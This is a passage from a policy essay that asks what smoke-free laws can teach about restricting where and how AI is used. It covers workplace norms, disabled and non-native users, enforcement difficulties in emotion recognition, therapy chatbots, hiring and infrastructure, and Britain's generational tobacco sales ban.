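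Organisations can also publish limits on their own use. One AI policy group tells its staff, who use AI every day, not to let it make value judgments or begin their reasoning for them. It also tells them to stop and talk to a person after 90 minutes alone with a chatbot on one high-stakes question. Colleagues who notice a problem raise it informally, and take it to a team meeting only if it persists. Such a norm depends on people admitting how they use AI, so it would probably fail in an office where they expected contempt for admitting it. The 90-minute limit could also interrupt useful work, such as revising a long draft in response to criticism from AI.

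### People who rely on AI

Disapproval of AI use may fall hardest on the people who most need AI. Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Many used AI for tasks that are hard with a screen reader, a program that reads on-screen text aloud. AI could search long error logs or describe a technical diagram, so they didn't have to keep asking sighted colleagues for help.

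Eight of the participants worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of them admitted using it secretly, some on a personal laptop. One described having to press a series of keys to find a message in a meeting's chat while everyone waited. Participants feared losing their jobs if they broke the rule and falling behind if they obeyed it. Their accounts show how a uniform ban can disadvantage a disabled employee, but the group was too small, and recruited too much through personal contacts, to show how common secret use is.

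AI also creates risks for these workers. They find its mistakes harder to spot, and may still have to ask a sighted colleague to check the output. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers treat AI as a possible disability accommodation.

A formal rule can exempt people with disabilities, but a social norm has no procedure for doing so. A blind programmer could avoid disapproval by explaining that she uses AI because of her disability, but some participants valued AI partly because it let them avoid disclosing theirs.

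People writing in a second language may face a similar problem if they use a chatbot to correct their grammar, because readers may assume it also supplied the ideas. Those who use no AI can also come under suspicion. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University found that seven AI detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The study tested software, so it does not show how people judge second-language writers who admit using AI.

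A norm against particular conduct would harm both groups less than contempt for anyone who uses AI. Schneider's rule against sending raw output, for example, would still let a blind programmer use AI to search an error log, as long as she explained the fault to her colleagues herself.

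## Which lessons from smoking carry over to AI

Restrictions on where people may use AI are only a few years old, while smoke-free laws go back about fifty years, so people often try to predict how an AI rule will turn out by looking at how smoking bans worked in bars and offices. The comparison helps only where AI resembles smoking in the respects that made those bans succeed or fail.

### Earlier comparisons with tobacco

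The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, compares how the tobacco and technology industries behave. She cites research on a ten-year campaign by the cigarette maker Philip Morris to stir up controversy over evidence that toxins cause disease. She argues that technology companies likewise fund academics and institutes, creating conflicts of interest that journalists often fail to mention. Her argument is a good reason to check who paid for a study of an AI ban, but it is not evidence about whether the ban would work.

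Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, urge universities to resist AI. They hope to ban it as governments banned smoking in public spaces, by giving it up themselves and demanding regulation of the industry. *“Uncritical AI Adoption” vs. the Gain Equation*, a reply by a writing teacher, objects that a university can keep cigarettes out of a classroom but not AI, because companies have built it into Word and Google. This objection is too strong, since school districts have blocked a good deal of AI. But schools do have to look for AI inside other products, which they never had to do with tobacco.

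*AI and cigarettes*, an undated essay, is mainly about norms. It attributes the decline of smoking to indoor bans, advertising limits, and films that stopped making smokers look cool, and concludes that critics should make AI look uncool too. It also opposes adding AI to the web browser Firefox, even in a safer form. Anil Dash had defended the idea, arguing that hundreds of millions of people already use AI and need tools that reduce the risk. The essay likens such tools to vapes, which it says drew in people who would never have smoked.

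Some of the essay's history is wrong. American smoking had been falling for decades before the 2000s, and the United States has never had a national ban on smoking in all indoor public places. The essay also suggests that vaping may be worse than smoking. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated 2026) describes vaping as less harmful than smoking and useful for quitting, but advises non-smokers not to vape. A better comparison would make the same distinction for AI, since a safer AI tool in a browser would help people who would otherwise use a riskier one but could harm people who would otherwise use none.

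Two other writers propose places without AI, but do not rely on the comparison with tobacco. Antonio Pele, a legal scholar writing in The Conversation in 2023, called for "AI-free sanctuaries". Under his proposal, people could opt out of AI in sensitive areas such as education and health without economic or social disadvantage, and have a human make the final decision about them. Pele wanted stronger regulation of AI's uses rather than a general ban, though he would have banned facial analysis in job interviews and AI-powered search engines.

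Unlike a ban, a right to opt out leaves AI available to those who want it. But a smoke-free law protects a waitress without her having to ask. Under Pele's scheme, an employee would have to tell her manager that she objected to his software, and she might not believe his promise that objecting would not affect her career.

Xie (2025), in *AI Contextual Framework*, divides society into three kinds of zone. In the first, AI could work freely on data-heavy, rule-based tasks such as predicting when machines need maintenance. In the second, which includes medical diagnosis and educational assessment, it could assist people but not replace them. In the third, which includes psychotherapy and palliative care, it could not take over from people. Xie leaves for later research who would draw the boundaries, how to settle disputes over them and what would make organisations comply. Smoke-free laws often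 fell short on these matters. The zones also depend largely on how much human contact a task involves, and much less on how much damage a failure could do, so software that controls a dam might end up in the zone with the fewest limits.

### How an analogy can mislead

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* lists 55 comparisons for AI, from a brain to a nuclear weapon. Tobacco is not among them, although "societal pollutant" is close. The choice of comparison matters because each one draws attention to some policies and away from others. In an experiment the review describes, people recommended more law enforcement when they read about crime as a "beast" than when they read about it as a "virus". Someone who compares AI with cigarettes will probably think of bans in public places, while someone who compares it with electricity may think of safety standards and cheap supply.

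LawAI warns that an analogy can miss an important trait of a technology or suggest one that it doesn't have. A false assumption may then end up in a legal definition. In the 1990s, for example, American export controls set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if computers would hardly improve.

An analogy that fits AI poorly can still be informative. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

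Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend that outsiders verify AI companies' safety claims, because cigarette companies hid what they knew about the risks of smoking from the public. But Bommasani and colleagues also point out that a government can largely regulate tobacco within its borders, whereas computing crosses them. And people can protect themselves by not smoking, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

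The point about opting out applies better to smokers than to the people around them. A barmaid in a smoky pub could not opt out either, except by leaving her job. Her problem was easier to solve because a government could give her clean air by changing the rules for one building.

### Six properties behind the results

Anyone in a bar can see or smell a cigarette, so waiters and customers can do much of the enforcement, and a researcher can check a venue in half an hour. Smokers in England largely stopped lighting up inside pubs after the ban, but achieving this would have taken far more inspectors if smoke were harder to detect. AI use usually leaves nothing for a bystander to notice. It took a journalist's investigation to reveal the face searches in Austin. Enforcing a rule on AI use therefore requires logs, purchase records or whistleblowers.

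Smoke also does most of its harm in the room where someone lights the cigarette. This is why smoke-free laws reduced how much smoke bystanders breathed, which is the best-supported finding about those laws, and why smokers who moved to the doorway did relatively little damage. The harm from AI may occur far from where someone uses it, as when a person makes a fake video in a bedroom and humiliates someone in another country.

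Someone usually controls the premises where a restriction applies, and the law can require that person to enforce it. Smoke-free laws could make publicans responsible for what their customers did, but had no one comparable to rely on in private homes, where the laws had at most an indirect effect. Schools, hospitals and employers control their premises too. But enforcement has to come from outside when the likely offender is the person in charge rather than a customer, as with an employer who wants to use AI to monitor staff.

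A smoker gains little by breaking an indoor ban, because he can go outside and have the same cigarette a few minutes later. That probably helps explain why so many smokers obeyed and why most national studies found little extra fall in smoking. People can gain much more by breaking a ban on AI, since it may save them hours of work. The teacher who replied to Guest and colleagues asked four teams in a writing workshop how they would divide their work with AI. Three were happy to let it do all the language revision, even after seeing examples of AI breaking the principles they had just learned. Businesses also have a reason to cheat if their competitors do. Café owners in Yerevan, for example, risked losing customers to neighbours that still allowed smoking.

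Judging a ban requires weighing the benefits it removes against the harm it prevents. Smokers enjoy smoking indoors, but it doesn't benefit bystanders, so researchers could count a fall in bystanders' exposure as a gain for them with no loss to offset it. A ban on AI may take a screen-reading aid from a blind programmer or a tutor from a child, and anyone who evaluates the ban has to count those losses too.

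Finally, a cigarette gives off much the same smoke today as it did in 2004, so Ireland's ban did not need redefining every year and researchers could compare measurements taken far apart. Vapes were a new product, and the British government obtained powers to create vape-free places only in 2026, well over a decade after they became popular. AI products change within months. A police force barred from using face recognition may instead buy software such as Track, which follows people by their clothes. A study that compares the years before and after an AI ban may therefore also be comparing two different technologies.

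### Four settings

The table applies these six properties to four uses of AI. The entries are judgments, and some would change with the details of the system.

| | Emotion recognition at work | Chatbots used as therapists | Screening of job applicants | AI agents running infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can bystanders see it? | Seldom | Seldom | No | No, but inspectors can |
| Does the harm stay in the place? | Mostly | No | Partly | No |
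| Does someone control the premises? | Yes, the likely offender | In a clinic, but not at home | Yes, the likely offender | Yes, usually a licensed company |
| Does the user gain from breaking the rule? | Probably little | Perhaps a lot, if no therapist is available | Often a lot | Possibly a lot |
| Are there large benefits? | Few, apart from safety and medical uses | Uncertain | Some | Potentially |
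| Does the technology keep changing? | Yes, towards analysing text | Yes, general chatbots keep improving | Yes, any chatbot can now rank CVs | Yes, agents do more on their own |

Emotion recognition at work is the closest match to smoking. The software puts pressure on the staff it monitors, and that pressure largely ends when the employer switches it off. Most workplaces would lose little of value without it. The main difference is that employees may not know about the software, so an inspector who sits in the office for half an hour, as observers did in Ethiopian bars, would learn almost nothing.

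A regulator would do better to ask suppliers for their customer lists. The EU ban on this use covers sellers as well as employers, and sellers are easier to find than a program running in the background because they have to advertise. Penalties also have to make up for a low chance of detection. Suppose an employer saves €50,000 a year by using banned software and has a 1 in 50 chance each year of being fined. The fine would have to exceed €2.5 million to outweigh the savings on average, but the maximum for a small firm with annual sales of €20 million is €1.4 million. Damage to the firm's reputation might make up the difference, but more inspections would do so more reliably.

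### Therapy and the general chatbot

Illinois forbids licensed therapists to let AI talk to clients therapeutically. A clinic can easily obey this ban, but its clients can still turn to a general-purpose chatbot on their phones. The displacement formula, U × c × (s × h2 − h1), gives the resulting change in net harm. Here U is the number of conversations with the clinic's tool, c is the share that the ban stops, and s is the share of the stopped conversations that move to the general chatbot. Because AI can help as well as harm, h1 and h2 are the net harm (harm minus benefit) per conversation with the clinic's tool and the general chatbot, respectively.

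Suppose clients have 1,000 conversations a week with the clinic's tool and the ban stops 950 of them. Suppose also that each conversation with the tool does 1 unit of net harm, while each one with the general chatbot does 3, because no therapist reads it and the chatbot may miss signs of a crisis. If 20 percent of the stopped conversations move to the general chatbot, total harm falls by 380 units. If 50 percent move, it rises by 475. The ban reduces total harm only if fewer than one-third move.

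Suppose instead that the clinic's tool does more good than harm, and each conversation with it provides 1 unit of net benefit, so that h1 is −1. The ban then makes people worse off by 950 units even if nobody switches to another chatbot, and by more if some switch to a harmful one. Evaluating a ban on AI therapy therefore starts with finding out whether supervised tools help or hurt clients, and which clients. Researchers who studied smoke-free laws did not face this question, because nobody thought secondhand smoke benefited bar staff.

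The formula treats a conversation that does not move to another machine as having no effect. Some clients would see a human therapist, which could help them more than either machine. Others would face a long waiting list and talk to nobody. A state that wanted to evaluate its ban would have to ask people where they sought help before and after it took effect, and many might not want to say.

A state could reduce the damage from displacement by lowering h2, for example by requiring general chatbots to recognise talk of suicide and direct users to human help. That duty would fall on the provider and apply wherever someone used the chatbot, so Illinois would then regulate the product as well as the clinic. Xie's ban on replacing human therapists would need similar support, because a zone without AI therapy is hard to maintain when clients can have the same conversation with a chatbot at home.

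### Hiring and infrastructure

Banning smoking in a room leaves cleaner air, but banning AI screening in recruitment leaves the decisions to people, who may be tired, prejudiced and faced with hundreds of CVs. Such a ban therefore helps applicants only if people decide more fairly than the software, and neither is reliably fair. Pele worries that a system that learns from successful past candidates will favour privileged ones. That concern is reasonable, but people chose those past candidates, so human screening may favour the privileged too.

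Software can spread an unfair decision further than one manager can. If a hundred employers buy the same program, an applicant it wrongly marks down may be rejected by all of them. A waitress who left a smoky pub, by contrast, was no longer exposed to its smoke. Recruiters could evade a ban by pasting applications into a general chatbot, which would leave the employer with no record of how the chatbot ranked applicants.

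The lessons from smoking support only a narrow ban on AI in hiring, such as a ban on analysing candidates' faces during interviews, because employers can judge what candidates say without that analysis. Employers using other screening software could record each decision so that inspectors can compare how different groups of applicants fare. The EU's coming conditions for hiring systems are closer to this approach than to a smoke-free law.

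Compliance should be easier to check for AI agents that run a power grid or a water system, because there are few operators, most need a licence, and a regulator can send engineers into the control room. A rule might require a person to approve every action that could cut off supply. But approval can become a formality if, for example, an agent proposes 600 actions an hour, which leaves the engineer on duty six seconds for each.

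Smoke-free laws are usually judged by average compliance, which is a poor measure of the risk in this setting. Customers get nearly all the benefit of a smoking ban if 99 bars out of 100 obey it, but a single power company that fails to control its AI agents may cause a blackout that spreads to its neighbours, even if the other 99 control theirs properly. A restriction on operators may still be worth having, particularly if staff practise running the system by hand, but the results from bars and restaurants give almost no guidance on how well it would work.

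### The measures that accompanied smoke-free laws

Governments seldom relied on smoke-free laws alone. In *Controlling tobacco supply and the endgame*, the public health researcher Simon Chapman lists the measures in the WHO's tobacco treaty, which include taxes, advertising bans, health warnings, public campaigns, help with quitting and protection from secondhand smoke. These measures reach different people. A tax raises the price of cigarettes even for someone who smokes alone in his garden, where no smoke-free law applies, and an advertising ban is meant partly for teenagers who have not started smoking.

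*Taming Tobacco* (2026), an essay on what the history of tobacco means for technology companies, argues that no single measure against the tobacco industry was enough. Lawsuits left the industry intact, health campaigns struggled for decades against its advertising budgets, and lobbyists blocked regulation. Progress came from combining these measures. In 1998, for example, 46 American states settled with the four largest cigarette makers, which agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, restrict marketing to minors and close the organisations they had used to cast doubt on the science.

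Stronger rules on the product also took years to defend. A 2011 Australian law replaced cigarette brands' colours and logos with drab packs and large warnings. Tobacco companies challenged the law and lost in the country's highest court in 2012. Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary so that it could sue under an investment treaty, and a tribunal dismissed that case only in 2015.

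The claim that only the combination of measures worked is hard to test because the measures overlapped. The overlap also limits what we can learn from smoke-free laws about AI. Studies that compare places with and without a ban estimate what the ban added where cigarettes were already taxed, smokers had already heard the warnings and many people already disapproved of smoking. They do not show what the ban would have achieved by itself. An AI restriction introduced without comparable measures could achieve less.

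Limits on sale have developed more slowly than smoke-free laws. Chapman notes that almost any business may sell tobacco, including suburban barbers, while only a trained pharmacist may sell prescription medicines. A 2021 review that combined 37 studies linked fewer tobacco shops to less smoking, but Chapman warns that shops may open where smokers already live. He also finds little evidence that enforcing age limits reduces smoking among children, because older friends buy cigarettes for them. An age limit on a chatbot would have the same weakness if a pupil could use her brother's account.

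### Britain's generational sales ban

From 1 January 2027, the Tobacco and Vapes Act will make it illegal to sell tobacco anywhere in the United Kingdom to people born on or after 1 January 2009. The ban will apply to them for life. Partridge (2026) reported the Act's final approval in April in *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026), adults may not buy tobacco for anyone born in 2009 or later either. Shops that break the rule risk a fine or prosecution. Smokers born before 2009 can still buy cigarettes, and according to the NHS, shops can still sell reusable vapes to all adults. The Act also lets the government extend smoke-free rules to playgrounds, hospitals and schools, after consultation and with parliament's approval. Britain is therefore adding a restriction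 on the product while preparing to restrict its use in more places.

*New year, new smokefree future*, published on 1 December by the anti-tobacco charity Action on Smoking and Health, projects that the share of people aged 14 to 30 who smoke will fall from 11.2 percent in 2023 to effectively zero by 2050. No country has had a generational ban long enough to test such a forecast. The Maldives introduced the first in November 2025, and New Zealand repealed its version before it took effect.

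### Can limits on place replace limits on the product?

Restricting where people could smoke was largely an adequate alternative to restricting cigarettes when the aim was to protect people from others' smoke. American bar workers got cleaner air from state and local laws while the federal government had almost no power over cigarettes themselves. Limits on the product would have been a poor substitute for those laws. Britain's sales ban will leave millions of older smokers free to buy cigarettes for the rest of their lives, so without the indoor ban, bar workers in 2027 would still have to breathe their smoke.

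By the same reasoning, a government can protect employees from emotion recognition now by restricting its use at work, without limiting how companies train models or waiting for agreement on more distant risks. An early restriction may also make later ones easier to pass. ASH's *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) calls Britain's smoke-free legislation a turning point and reports that public support for tobacco regulation grew with each new policy.

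Restricting where people smoke mostly did not help smokers themselves. England's indoor ban produced no measurable extra fall in smoking in its first 18 months. Only 9.8 percent of UK adults smoked in 2025, according to Clearing the Air's *UK smoking falls below one in 10*, but by then the country had also introduced plain packaging and graphic health warnings. Smoking still kills around 75,000 people a year in the UK, according to the NHS. Nearly twenty years after England banned smoking in pubs, parliament decided that restricting where people smoke was not enough.

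Supporters of limits on AI development worry mainly about harm that restricting where AI is used would not prevent, such as an attack with a stolen model or an accident in a developer's laboratory. They can also point out that policymakers had time to try again when tobacco policies failed. *Taming Tobacco* counts about forty years between clear evidence that smoking causes lung cancer and a partial legal settlement. Bommasani and colleagues think society has to settle the rules for AI in only a fraction of the time it spent debating seat belts.

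Even so, the experience with tobacco cannot show that limits on AI development would work. Taxes, plain packaging and age limits affect the price, appearance and sale of a finished product, and their closest equivalents in AI are rules on release and sale. Cigarettes were not becoming much more powerful every few months, so no government had to decide whether to stop their development. The nuclear programmes that Hatz's sources examine are a closer comparison for that decision, because governments have tried to control the materials needed to build a bomb as well as the use of the finished weapon.
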